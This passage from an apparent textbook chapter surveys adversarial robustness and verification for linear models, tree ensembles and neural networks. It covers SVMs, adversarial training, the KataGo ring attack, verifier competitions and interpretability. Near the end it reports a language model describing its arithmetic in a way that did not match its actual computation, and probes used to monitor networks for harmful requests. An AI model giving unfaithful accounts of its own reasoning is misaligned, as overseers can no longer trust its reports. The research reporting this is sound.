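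Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, found a case in which robust training and regularization are identical. Suppose the attacker has a total budget c to divide among the training examples, and no linear model can separate the two classes perfectly. The worst-case total loss is then the ordinary total loss plus c‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights. The attacker does best to use the whole budget on an example the model already gets wrong, because every bit of change there adds to the loss. Such an example always exists because the classes can't be separated perfectly.

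An ordinary regularised support vector machine is therefore already robust to an attacker who has a limited total budget for all the examples. Xu and colleagues considered it overly conservative to give every example its own budget. That seems right for measurement errors, which rarely all fall in the worst direction for the model. But dishonest loan applicants don't share a budget, so the lender needs the stricter formula. The lender can also replace ε‖w‖₁ with Σ εⱼ|wⱼ|, which gives each fact its own budget. The budget would be zero for age and large for yesterday's bank balance, which would move weight towards facts that applicants can't easily change.

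Robust training may reduce a linear model's accuracy only slightly when the data require strong regularisation anyway. Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of 504 wheat lines from their whole genomes. The robust model explained 35% of the variation, against 38% for a carefully tuned Lasso, a difference well within the uncertainty. Their solver took under five minutes, while a general-purpose one had not finished after a day. But a linear model has few ways to become more robust. It can't flatten its score around each training example, and as the budget grows it can only shrink its weights until it makes the same prediction for every input.

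Kernel machines can flatten their scores in this way, and Yadav and colleagues raised their robust accuracy further with an approximate form of adversarial training.

### Trees

An ordinary decision tree picks the threshold that best separates the training examples, even if many of them lie close to it. Suppose a threshold of 40% debt separates good and bad loans slightly better than one of 55%, but hundreds of applicants have debts between 38% and 42%. An attacker who can shift debt by two percentage points can move any of those applicants across the 40% threshold. The 55% threshold is safer if few applicants are near it.

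Chen and colleagues built this reasoning into training. For each possible threshold, their method finds the examples within ε of it, considers how an attacker would move them to make the split least useful, and scores the threshold on that outcome. Checking every combination of moves would take far too long, so for boosted trees they check only four cases: the nearby examples all stay put, all move left, all move right, or all switch sides.

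On handwritten digits, the average change needed to fool an ensemble of 200 boosted trees rose from 0.072 to 0.373, and clean accuracy stayed at 98.0%. Results were worse on tabular data. On an RNA dataset, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%, while the smallest successful change, found here by exact search, rose only from 0.034 to 0.054. On simulated particle collisions, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.9%. Digits are probably easier to protect because most of their pixels are almost fully black or white, which leaves an empty range in the middle for a threshold, whereas a column such as income has no such gap.

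Their method only estimates the worst case. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) shows how to compute it exactly for boosted stumps, which are trees with a single test. Each stump uses one fact, so the attacker's best change to income doesn't depend on what they do to debt. For each fact, the computer tries every interval between thresholds within the attacker's reach and keeps the most damaging one. Adding up the damage across all the facts gives the exact worst case.

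Deeper trees test several facts together, so this shortcut fails. For these, Andriushchenko and Hein find the worst leaf the attacker could reach in each tree separately and add up those leaves' outputs. The attacker may not be able to reach all of them with one change, so the sum can underestimate the model's robustness but never overestimate it. Training then adds trees that improve this guaranteed score.

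The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack. An exact search, rather than a particular attack, produced the second figure.

| Task and ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary boosted trees | Chen and colleagues | Andriushchenko and Hein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 99.3% → 19.0% | 99.3% → 86.9% | 99.3% → 93.4% |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 77.3% → 44.8% | 77.9% → 59.7% | 72.7% → 64.3% |
| RNA molecules, 0.025 | 96.6% → 62.4% | 89.8% → 75.8% | 93.1% → 78.7% |
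| Digits 2 and 6, 0.3 | 99.6% → 10.4% | 99.5% → 93.1% | 99.3% → 96.2% |
| Speed signs 30 and 70, 8/255 | 85.8% → 68.6% | 88.5% → 71.2% | 86.2% → 79.1% |

The provable method is the most robust on every task here. It doesn't reduce clean accuracy on breast cancer, but it reduces it by more than four points on diabetes. Training is also slower, and in the worst case its time grows with the square of the number of examples, so ten times as many records could take a hundred times as long. Even with this method, trees classify images poorly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust trees got 41.5% of unaltered photographs right and 25.3% under attack.

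### Models that an attacker can't fool by adding things

Some attackers can only add to an input, as when Biggio and colleagues attacked the PDF detectors. With a monotone malware detector, such additions don't help the attacker, because adding keywords to a file can never lower its suspicion score f. If every entry in x′ is at least as large as the matching entry in x, then f(x′) ≥ f(x).

A linear model is monotone if none of its weights is negative. Boosted trees are monotone if each tree is built so that raising an input never lowers the output, and common tree software offers this as a setting. A network is also monotone if its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease.

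In 2018 Incer and colleagues trained a monotone detector on more than a million programs, using only features that an attacker could increase but not decrease. When they set it to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless programs, it detected 62% of newer malware. They reported a drop in detection of about 13% compared with an unrestricted detector. The monotone detector has to ignore evidence that a program is harmless, because an attacker could copy that evidence.

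The lender would face the same trade-off. If repaid loans can never raise the score, an applicant gains nothing by repaying several small loans before asking for a large one, but honest borrowers also stop benefiting from their good records. Monotonicity also does not protect against an applicant who hides a debt, because hiding a debt removes information instead of adding it.

### Networks

Adversarial training sets up a contest between an attacker, who picks the worst permitted change to each training example, and a defender, who picks the weights that do best against those changes. In 2017 Madry and colleagues made the standard version of this into a min-max problem:

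min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ is the network's weights, δ is the attacker's change and L is the loss. A formula gives the inner maximum for a linear model, but nobody can compute it for networks in general. The software instead estimates it by running an iterated gradient attack on each batch of training examples, then updates the weights on the altered batch. As the weights change, old attacks stop working, so the software has to find new ones.

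The usual attack takes ten steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that this makes each training step require nine times as much computation. That might mean minutes instead of seconds for the small loan network, but it is a serious expense for a large image classifier.

A one-step attack takes much less computation, but training with it can fail in a way that ordinary tests miss. In an example from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained this way on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 12/255 classified 80.2% of unaltered pictures correctly but none of the attacked ones. It had learned to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones.

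*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that tracks progress using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a 2024 network from Bartoldson and colleagues leads with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026.

A modified version of the same network scores higher against AutoAttack, at 75.28%. But an attack that accounts for the modification lowers this to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the AutoAttack figures and names the modified network the most robust, which overstates the best result so far by about 1.5 percentage points.

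Bunzel mainly asks how much accuracy on unaltered pictures these networks lose. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison average 87.5%, about 7.6 points less than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The best robust networks lose less, but even the leading one gets about 6.3% of unaltered pictures wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary network, so a user who never faces an attacker would see more than twelve times as many mistakes.

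Adversarial training can also make a network worse at handling changes not made by an attacker. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network got 74.4% of pictures right in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Averaged across many kinds of image damage, though, adversarial training helped.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They fitted curves to smaller runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however large the network and dataset became. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. That estimate extends the curves a long way and assumes current methods, so a better method could make it obsolete.

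They also found that people give the original label to only about 90% of the attacked pictures, because the attack changes the rest so much that the label no longer fits. The human test was small, but if its result holds, a perfect score at this perturbation limit would be undesirable, since the network would have to, for example, label a picture a horse when it no longer looks like one.

### Does robustness take less complexity or more?

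Robust training has often needed more complex models, despite the rule of thumb that simpler models are safer. Madry and colleagues found that a small network could learn to classify digits with ordinary training, but gave every image the same label when trained against a strong attack. On some datasets, Chen and colleagues needed deeper trees for robust training to match the accuracy of ordinary trees. A robust model has to classify correctly both each example and all the inputs close to it, which can require a more complicated boundary between the classes.

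Three theoretical results help to explain what robustness requires. Each depends on assumptions that may not hold for real data.

**Accuracy can conflict with robustness.** Tsipras and colleagues (2019) constructed a task with one strong feature, which indicates the right class 95% of the time, and many weak ones, like the inputs of the 10,000-input model, which together identify the class almost perfectly. An attacker can reverse the weak features but can't change the strong one enough to matter. They proved that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% robust accuracy.

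This is because the strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, and a classifier with only 1% errors overall must side with the weak features in at least four-fifths of them. An attacker can create the same disagreement in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right, and the classifier will again side with the weak features at least four-fifths of the time. It is then right in at most a fifth of those cases, or 19% of all cases. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

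The proof holds for any amount of training data and classifiers of any complexity, so more data or a more complex classifier can't remove the conflict. It does assume that the most accurate prediction depends on features an attacker can reverse. Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that common image datasets don't fit this assumption. In CIFAR-10, images from different classes are at least about 0.21 apart in ℓ∞ distance, nearly seven times the usual attack budget of 8/255. A classifier could in principle label every image correctly and keep the same label under any change within that budget. Yang and colleagues attributed the loss of accuracy to training methods that don't find such a classifier.

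Their measurement covers only the pictures in the dataset, and the label changes that Bartoldson and colleagues found suggest some conflict between robustness and accuracy remains at this budget. The conflict doesn't appear on every task. When Goodfellow and colleagues used one-step adversarial training on digits, with a larger network, error on unaltered digits fell from 0.94% to 0.78%. For loans, Tsipras and colleagues' assumption is plausible, because some useful facts are easy to manipulate and repayment is never fully predictable from the others.

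**Robustness can take more data.** Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied two classes whose inputs follow bell curves around opposite centres. With suitable settings, one training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, however many values each input has. But for a fixed ℓ∞ budget, the number of examples needed for a robust classifier grows roughly with √d, where d is the number of values per input (√d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph). This holds for every learning method.

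The result depends on how the data are distributed. In the second example, every input value is either +1 or −1, much like the pixels in an image of a digit, which are mostly close to black or white. A linear model again needs many more training examples to become robust. But if the model first rounds each value to the nearer of the two, this erases small changes and one training example is enough. Here, making the model slightly more complex greatly reduces the data it needs.

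Later work on images mostly supports the need for more data. In 2019 Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and raised the best robust accuracy by more than five percentage points. The leading network was trained on even more, including 300 million artificial images. However, Min, Chen and Karbasi showed in 2021 that in some simple settings with a strong attacker, extra examples make an adversarially trained model generalise worse.

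**Smooth memorisation takes many parameters.** Bubeck and Sellke (2021) considered models that fit their training examples very closely. About n parameters are typically enough to fit n examples, but the fitted score may then swing sharply between them. They measured this with the Lipschitz constant, the most that the score can change per unit of ℓ2 change in the input. Ignoring smaller factors, they proved that a model with p parameters must have

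Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p).

A model with p = n therefore has a constant of at least about √d. To keep the constant from growing with d, the model needs about nd parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million.

The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the model fits them more closely than that noise should allow. It also assumes inputs are spread out roughly as in a bell curve in many dimensions, and that the parameters are of reasonable size and affect the output smoothly. Real pictures vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so the practical requirement may be much lower than nd. In 2023, Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped the assumption about how inputs are spread, and could prove only that p must grow with n.

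The first condition matters most for the lender. With 5,000 borrowers and ten facts, nd is 50,000, about ten times the size of the loan network. Yet a logistic regression with 11 numbers can have a very smooth score, because it doesn't fit every unlucky default and so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The leading CIFAR-10 network can be far smaller than nd for the same reason. With its 300 million training pictures, nd would be nearly a trillion.

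The theorem gives a minimum size for one kind of smooth model but doesn't guarantee that a larger model will be robust. Yadav and colleagues cite work by Hassani and Javanmard in which extra parameters make random feature models less robust on new data. In Yadav and colleagues' own experiments, adding random features usually made such models more robust, except for one combination of kernel and loss. A larger model has room for a robust solution, but whether training finds one depends on the data and the method.

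### Go programs

Capability alone does not make a model robust. KataGo, a leading Go program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, plays far better than any human. In 2023 Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program that beat it in more than 97% of games, even though the attacker lost to amateurs. The attacker won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones that the network wrongly evaluated as safe, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. A strong amateur learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

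Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training a new attacker against each.

| Defence | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the ring trick, by KataGo's developers | 91% |
| Repeatedly training new attackers and then training KataGo against them | 81% |
| Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly | 78% |

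The first two defences are forms of adversarial training, and they protected KataGo against the attacks it had trained on. The third tested whether the weakness came from the way convolutional networks build a representation of the board from small patches. The weakness evidently came at least partly from something else.

Most of the reliable new attacks on KataGo were variations on the same ring trick. The program had learned to handle particular rings without learning to judge rings in general. This happened even though Go should be an easy game in which to defend a network. The rules fix exactly what an attacker may do, and a program can play as many training games as its owners can afford. The final score also settles who won, so Go avoids CIFAR-10's problem of altered pictures that no longer fit their labels.

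## How hard it is to prove or explain what a model will do

Each defence of KataGo failed against an attacker trained to beat it. A proof of robustness would end this cycle of defence and attack, because it also covers attacks nobody has thought of. How hard it is to find a proof depends on the type of model and the property to be proved.

### Three questions about one decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared models by how much work a computer must do to explain a single decision. They considered models whose inputs are yes-or-no facts. Suppose the lender has a linear model with five of them:

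score = −5 + 4 × (steady job) + 3 × (owns a home) + 2 × (has savings) + 1 × (existing customer) − 5 × (missed payment).

Each fact counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and the lender approves any score above zero. An existing customer with a steady job, a home, savings and no missed payments scores 5 and gets the loan. Barceló and colleagues ask three questions about such a decision:

- What is the smallest change that would reverse it? Here it is one fact, because a missed payment would bring the score down to zero.
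- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it, whatever the other facts are? Here it takes three. An applicant with a steady job, a home and no missed payments always scores at least 2.
- If only some facts are known, what share of the possible applicants would the model approve? With a steady job and no missed payments, six of the eight combinations of the other three facts lead to approval.

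A computer can answer all three by trying every combination of five facts, since there are only 32. With 60 facts there are more than 10¹⁸ combinations, so it needs a better method.

Computer scientists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If a method takes n² steps, doubling the size quadruples the number of steps. In a search through every combination of yes-or-no facts, adding just one fact doubles the number of combinations to check.

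For many problems, nobody has found a polynomial-time method, but a computer can check a proposed answer quickly. It may be hard to determine whether any three changes would reverse a lender's decision, but if someone names three changes, the lender can check them by running the model. The hardest problems of this kind are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would lead to polynomial-time methods for all the others, and most researchers believe that none exists.

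The table gives Barceló and colleagues' results, including those for a fourth question, whether a given set of facts guarantees the decision.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Whether given facts guarantee the decision | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | As hard as an NP-complete problem |
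| Smallest set of facts that guarantees it | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Probably harder than NP-complete |
| Share of completions that the model accepts | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A linear model makes the first three questions easy because each fact always has the same effect. To find the smallest change, the computer ranks the facts by how much reversing each one would lower the score, then reverses them in that order until the decision changes. The facts in a network can't be ranked this way because the effect of one can depend on all the others.

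Neither conventional model makes every question easy to answer. The facts tested along an applicant's path through a decision tree guarantee the decision, but a smaller set of facts might be enough, and finding the smallest such set is NP-complete. This hardly matters for a six-level tree, because the path already explains the decision with at most six facts.

The last row is more surprising because, by this measure, a linear model is as hard to analyse as a network. #P-complete problems are the counting counterparts of NP-complete ones, and researchers believe they are even harder. For a tree, a computer can avoid this difficulty by working out what share of applicants reaches each approving leaf and adding up the shares. For a linear model, it has to count how many combinations of weights add up to more than a cutoff, and in general nobody knows an efficient way to do that exactly.

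In practice, the lender can usually work around this problem. If the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can keep a running tally of how many combinations give each total. Running any of the three models on 10,000 randomly chosen completions usually gives the share to within a percentage point.

These results describe worst cases, and an NP-complete problem can be easy on the examples that arise in practice. They also provide little evidence about how well people understand the models. Barceló and colleagues claim only that ease of computation mostly agrees with common opinion about which models are easier to interpret, not that it is the right definition of interpretability.

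A set of if-then rules looks about as readable as a decision tree, but Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, found that some explanations are harder to compute for rule sets. Many of these difficulties are related to checking whether a model gives everyone the same answer. For a tree, a computer only has to look at the leaves. Rules can overlap, so their combined effect is harder to see. Suppose one rule refuses anyone with a missed payment, another refuses anyone without savings, and a third refuses anyone who has savings and no missed payments. Together they refuse every applicant, though no single rule does. This is easy to spot with three rules but can be very hard with hundreds.

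### Where conventional models lose their advantage

The lender is more likely to use an ensemble than a single tree. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) showed that when trees or linear models vote on a decision, all four questions are as hard to answer as they are for a neural network.

The problem stays hard even if every tree has a small fixed size. With only a few trees, several kinds of explanation can be computed in polynomial time, but combining just two linear models is enough to make the questions hard. Suppose a lender approves an applicant only if two models both do. One approves weighted totals of at least 1,000, and the other uses the same weights but approves totals of at most 1,000. A successful applicant must then have a total of exactly 1,000, and finding facts whose weights add up to an exact total is a well-known NP-complete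 problem. The difficulty comes from the voting, since adding the two models' scores would give another linear model.

Voting also makes it harder to compute Shapley values, a popular way of dividing credit for a prediction among the inputs. An input's Shapley value is the average amount by which revealing it changes the prediction, over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. Bassan and colleagues show that these values are quick to compute for one tree but intractable for a voting ensemble, even if the inputs are independent. Common software for boosted trees avoids the problem by explaining the total score instead of the final decision. An input's Shapley value for the total score is the sum of its Shapley values for the individual trees, so the software can treat each tree separately.

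Finding the worst input is not as simple. Chen and colleagues showed that a computer can check a single tree in time proportional to its size. For an ensemble, Andriushchenko and Hein add up the outputs of each tree's worst leaf. This is quick, but it can make a model look more fragile than it is, because there may be no single input that reaches all of those leaves.

Chen and colleagues' method accounts for the overlaps by treating them as a graph. It discards every leaf that the attacker can't reach within the budget and links any two remaining leaves from different trees whose boxes overlap. If every pair in a group of boxes overlaps, all the boxes share a common region. An input can therefore reach a combination of leaves, one from each tree, exactly when all those leaves are linked to one another. The attacker wins if the outputs of any such group, called a clique, add up to the wrong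 answer.

Listing every clique takes too long for a large ensemble, so the method works in stages:

1. It divides the trees into small groups, such as pairs.
2. Within each group, it lists the combinations of leaves whose boxes overlap. The overlap of several boxes is itself a box, so each combination can be treated as a single leaf of a larger tree.
3. It adds up the worst output from each group, without checking whether those outputs are compatible. If the total is still on the right side of the cutoff, the decision is safe.
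4. If not, it merges the groups into larger ones and tries again.

The user can stop after any stage and still have a valid guarantee. For an ensemble of 200 trees trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits, the method took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for an exact search. It proved that 78% of the test images were classified correctly and would stay so under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.2. The method gives a lower limit on the size of the smallest successful attack, while the exact search finds the size itself. On these digits the limit was close, averaging 0.253 against an exact 0.264. On simulated particle collisions the limit was looser, at 0.0063 against 0.0084, but the method took 1.4 seconds instead of 59 minutes.

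The same method can check other sets of inputs. The lender could let each fact about an applicant in turn take any value while the rest stay fixed, to find out which facts could not have changed the decision on their own.

The exact version of the clique method runs in polynomial time if the number of facts is fixed, but that doesn't make it practical. With ten facts and 500 trees of 64 leaves each, Chen and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit of roughly 10⁴⁸ steps.

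Another approach is to train an ensemble to be easy to check. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) require that whenever two trees test the same feature, their thresholds differ by more than twice the maximum size of an attack. Changing any one feature can then affect at most one tree. Attacks on different trees use different features and don't interfere, so the checker can find the smallest attack that makes each tree wrong and work out whether the attacker can make a majority wrong without exceeding that maximum size.

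One experiment used images of the digits 2 and 6 and a budget of 0.015. Checking a specially trained model of 101 trees on the whole test set took 129 seconds. For an ordinary forest of the same size, a leading checker took 14,448 seconds and left 190 images unresolved. Both models got 99% of unaltered images right, and the specially trained one was also more robust.

The restriction lowered accuracy more on other data. On a malware dataset, it fell from 98% to 88% at the largest budget, but the accuracy that the checkers could guarantee rose from 78% to 88%.

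The restriction would also be tight for the lender. At a budget of 0.04, thresholds on the same fact would have to be more than 0.08 apart, so at most 13 trees could test any one fact. With ten facts, the lender could use at most 130 trees. The method suits cases where the data has many columns, the budget is small, or both.

### Proving properties of neural networks

As long as the same units stay active, the loan network is a weighted sum of its inputs, and standard software can quickly find the worst input. But units switch on and off as the inputs change. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), far too many to check one by one.

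Verifiers usually avoid this by calculating bounds on each unit's output. Suppose two units in the loan network both compute max(0, z), where z can be anything from −1 to 1 within the attack budget, and the final score is the first unit minus the second plus 0.4. The units always cancel, so the score is always 0.4 and the approval is safe. A verifier has to prove this without trying every z.

The simplest method keeps only a range for each unit. Each unit can output anything from 0 to 1, so the method calculates a lower bound on the score of 0 − 1 + 0.4 = −0.6. This bound is too pessimistic, because the first unit can't be 0 while the second is 1.

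A better method encloses each unit between two straight lines. Between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above (z + 1)/2 and never below αz, for any α from 0 to 1. Using the lower line for the first unit and the upper line for the second gives

score ≥ αz − (z + 1)/2 + 0.4 = (α − ½)z − 0.1.

The best choice is α = ½, which removes z and leaves a lower limit of −0.1. This is much closer to the true value but still below zero.

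The verifier then branches, or splits the problem into cases. If z is negative, both units are off and the score is 0.4. If z is positive, both units equal z and the score is z − z + 0.4 = 0.4. Both cases are safe, which completes the proof. Each further split can double the number of cases, so in the worst case the verifier has to check all 2³⁰⁰ patterns. With good limits, it settles most cases early and has far fewer to check.

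*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools. The winner combines straight-line limits, automatic choice of α, and branching. The table gives its results on three sets of networks.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Task | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | About 13,000 | 186 queries on 45 networks | 186 |
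| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 18 queries on one network | 18 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 queries | 123 |

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units. It takes five inputs that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, and recommends whether and how sharply to turn. One property requires the score for "no conflict" to stay within a limit whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. When researchers first checked these networks, in 2017, some queries took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved that the property held in 139 queries and found inputs that violated it in the other 47. The loan network has ten inputs but fewer than half as many units, so tools may well be able to settle questions about it too.

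VGG16 is about ten thousand times larger, but each of the 18 queries on it covers only changes to a single photograph. Some let only one pixel change, so most of the network's units have little room to switch on or off. Other photographs would need separate proofs.

The vision transformers are tiny by comparison but harder to verify. The team behind the winning tool proposed this test and cut the networks down to two or three layers, which left them with only about 60% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. The allowed change was 1/255, a single step of brightness. The team removed photographs that a simple method could prove safe or for which a standard attack could change the network's answer, so the remaining ones were difficult. Another tool reported proofs for all 200, but wrong proofs may go undetected on this set, and the same tool gave wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

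Attention layers make a transformer harder to verify because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. In a simpler network, each changing quantity is multiplied only by a fixed weight. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tightened the bounds on these products. For example, if q and k both lie between 0 and 1, then qk is at most q and at most k. Earlier work used only one of these bounds, which is loose when the other is much smaller. They use the smaller of the two, written as q − max(0, q − k). The max term has the same form as a ReLU, an ordinary network unit, so existing methods can handle it.

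One verification method gave tighter results on most of 1,400 tasks, but the models were small classifiers that judge whether a text is positive or negative. The paper presenting the method describes the verification of transformers as still "at a very early stage".

### Checking the checker

If a verifier finds that a property fails, it supplies an input that breaks it, and anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on that input. A claim that no such input exists is harder to check, because the verifier may have a bug. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-place tool and one from the winner. They want future verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Even a correct proof may assume the network's arithmetic is exact, whereas computers round their results, which can matter when a score is very close to the cutoff.

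Vibecheck, the tool in second place, had no wrong answers in the main contest and scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Writing a good verifier has evidently become much easier, which makes independent checks of verifiers' answers more useful.

### How much accuracy a proof costs

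Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still far below ordinary accuracy, even for networks designed to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues report figures for four such networks. Here "unresolved" means the share of test pictures for which the winning tool found neither a proof nor a successful attack within 1,000 seconds.

| Network and ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
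|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wider, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, the best certified network in the table gets about half as many images right as the leading RobustBench network does under attack, but its correct answers are proven to hold for any perturbation up to that size. Getting a guarantee at this size therefore means giving up a great deal of accuracy.

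Of the two networks at 2/255, the wider one has lower certified accuracy, but its true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, depending on the pictures the verifier left unresolved. The range for the narrower one is 66.0% to 72.6%. The wider network might therefore be more robust, but the verifier did not settle this even after using more than 16 days of computing time on that network's unresolved pictures.

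Conventional models don't do better on these pictures. Andriushchenko and Hein's robust trees are easier to analyse than the certified networks, but at 8/255 they were less accurate, both on unaltered pictures and under attack.

### Can people use a readable model?

A proof can only cover a property that someone thought to state. People who read a model may notice a problem they weren't looking for, which is one of Rudin's reasons for preferring readable models. The best-known example concerns pneumonia.

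In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a rule-learning program trained on the same data produced the strange rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

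The pattern was real because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A model that used the pattern to send them home would have taken away the care that had protected them. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could read the network to find out what else it had learned. The researchers decided the network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

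Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with data on 14,199 patients. They used a model that adds together readable curves and is closely related to the explainable boosting machine. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. The curves showed the asthma effect again, along with similar effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Doctors could remove or redraw a suspicious curve without retraining the model.

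An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the test patients had received the same treatment as the training patients. Correcting the model might have lowered its score. The readers also needed medical knowledge, because someone who knew nothing about asthma or hospital practice could have understood the rule and seen nothing wrong with it.

Controlled experiments have been less encouraging. In experiments published in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model had either two features or eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its predictions. Both models gave the same predictions, so any difference in participants' responses had to come from the presentation.

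People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, but the researchers found no sign that these people made better use of its predictions. When the model made a large mistake, such as overpricing a small one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct it. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them. When the researchers drew attention to the apartment's unusual features, the difference largely disappeared.

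Those participants were members of the public, but experts also have trouble. In 2020 Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used two interpretability tools, one of which displayed the curves of a model like Caruana's. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explaining an AI system's recommendations made people more likely to accept them, whether the recommendations were right or wrong.

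In the pneumonia case, doctors reviewed the whole model before anyone relied on it and had time to ask why asthma seemed protective, whereas the people pricing apartments in the experiments judged one case at a time. This suggests that a lender's readable model will be more useful to a specialist who reviews it before release than to a loan officer who sees its weights next to each application.

### Reading a neural network

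Nobody can learn much from a network's weights directly, so researchers have tried to explain networks in other ways. Many early methods produced a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a decision, but some of these methods were misleading. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained networks' weights with random numbers and found that some methods still gave very similar maps, so those maps could not have been showing what the networks had learned.

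More recent work looks for recognisable concepts in a network's internal activity. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a second network to break down the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model, into as many as 34 million features. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers increased that feature's activity, the model kept mentioning the bridge. This is stronger evidence than a heat map because changing the feature changed the output in the expected way.

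In 2025 the company's researchers traced how such features affect one another in a later model. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in schools, so its explanation was not a reliable guide to the calculation. The tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even these accounts left out parts of the calculation.

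Also in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether features of this kind could help detect harmful requests. A simpler method, a linear classifier trained directly on the network's internal activity, did better, and the team moved effort away from the more elaborate one. A conventional model can therefore be useful for monitoring a network, even where it could not replace the network.

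Researchers have got further with some smaller networks. Biloš and colleagues explain TabPFN as a weighted vote, and this explanation correctly predicted which kinds of tampering would break the model, which is good evidence that it is at least partly right. But the vote accounts for only about four-fifths of the variation in TabPFN's predictions, so a lender could not rely on it to explain every refusal.

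## Why general-purpose models are harder to test

All of these methods, from attacks to proofs, are designed for a model that does one task. A lender can test a loan model on old applications because each record shows whether the borrower repaid. A chat assistant may draft a letter, explain a contract and book a flight, and no dataset contains the right answers to everything people might ask it to do.

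Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that this breadth makes attacks on large language models (LLMs) harder to define, find and score. They know the older problems well; one of them, Nicholas Carlini, helped design the attack that defeated defensive distillation. They also point out that researchers have not solved even the simple version of the problem, in which an attacker changes each pixel's brightness by a few steps.

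### A spam filter and a chat assistant

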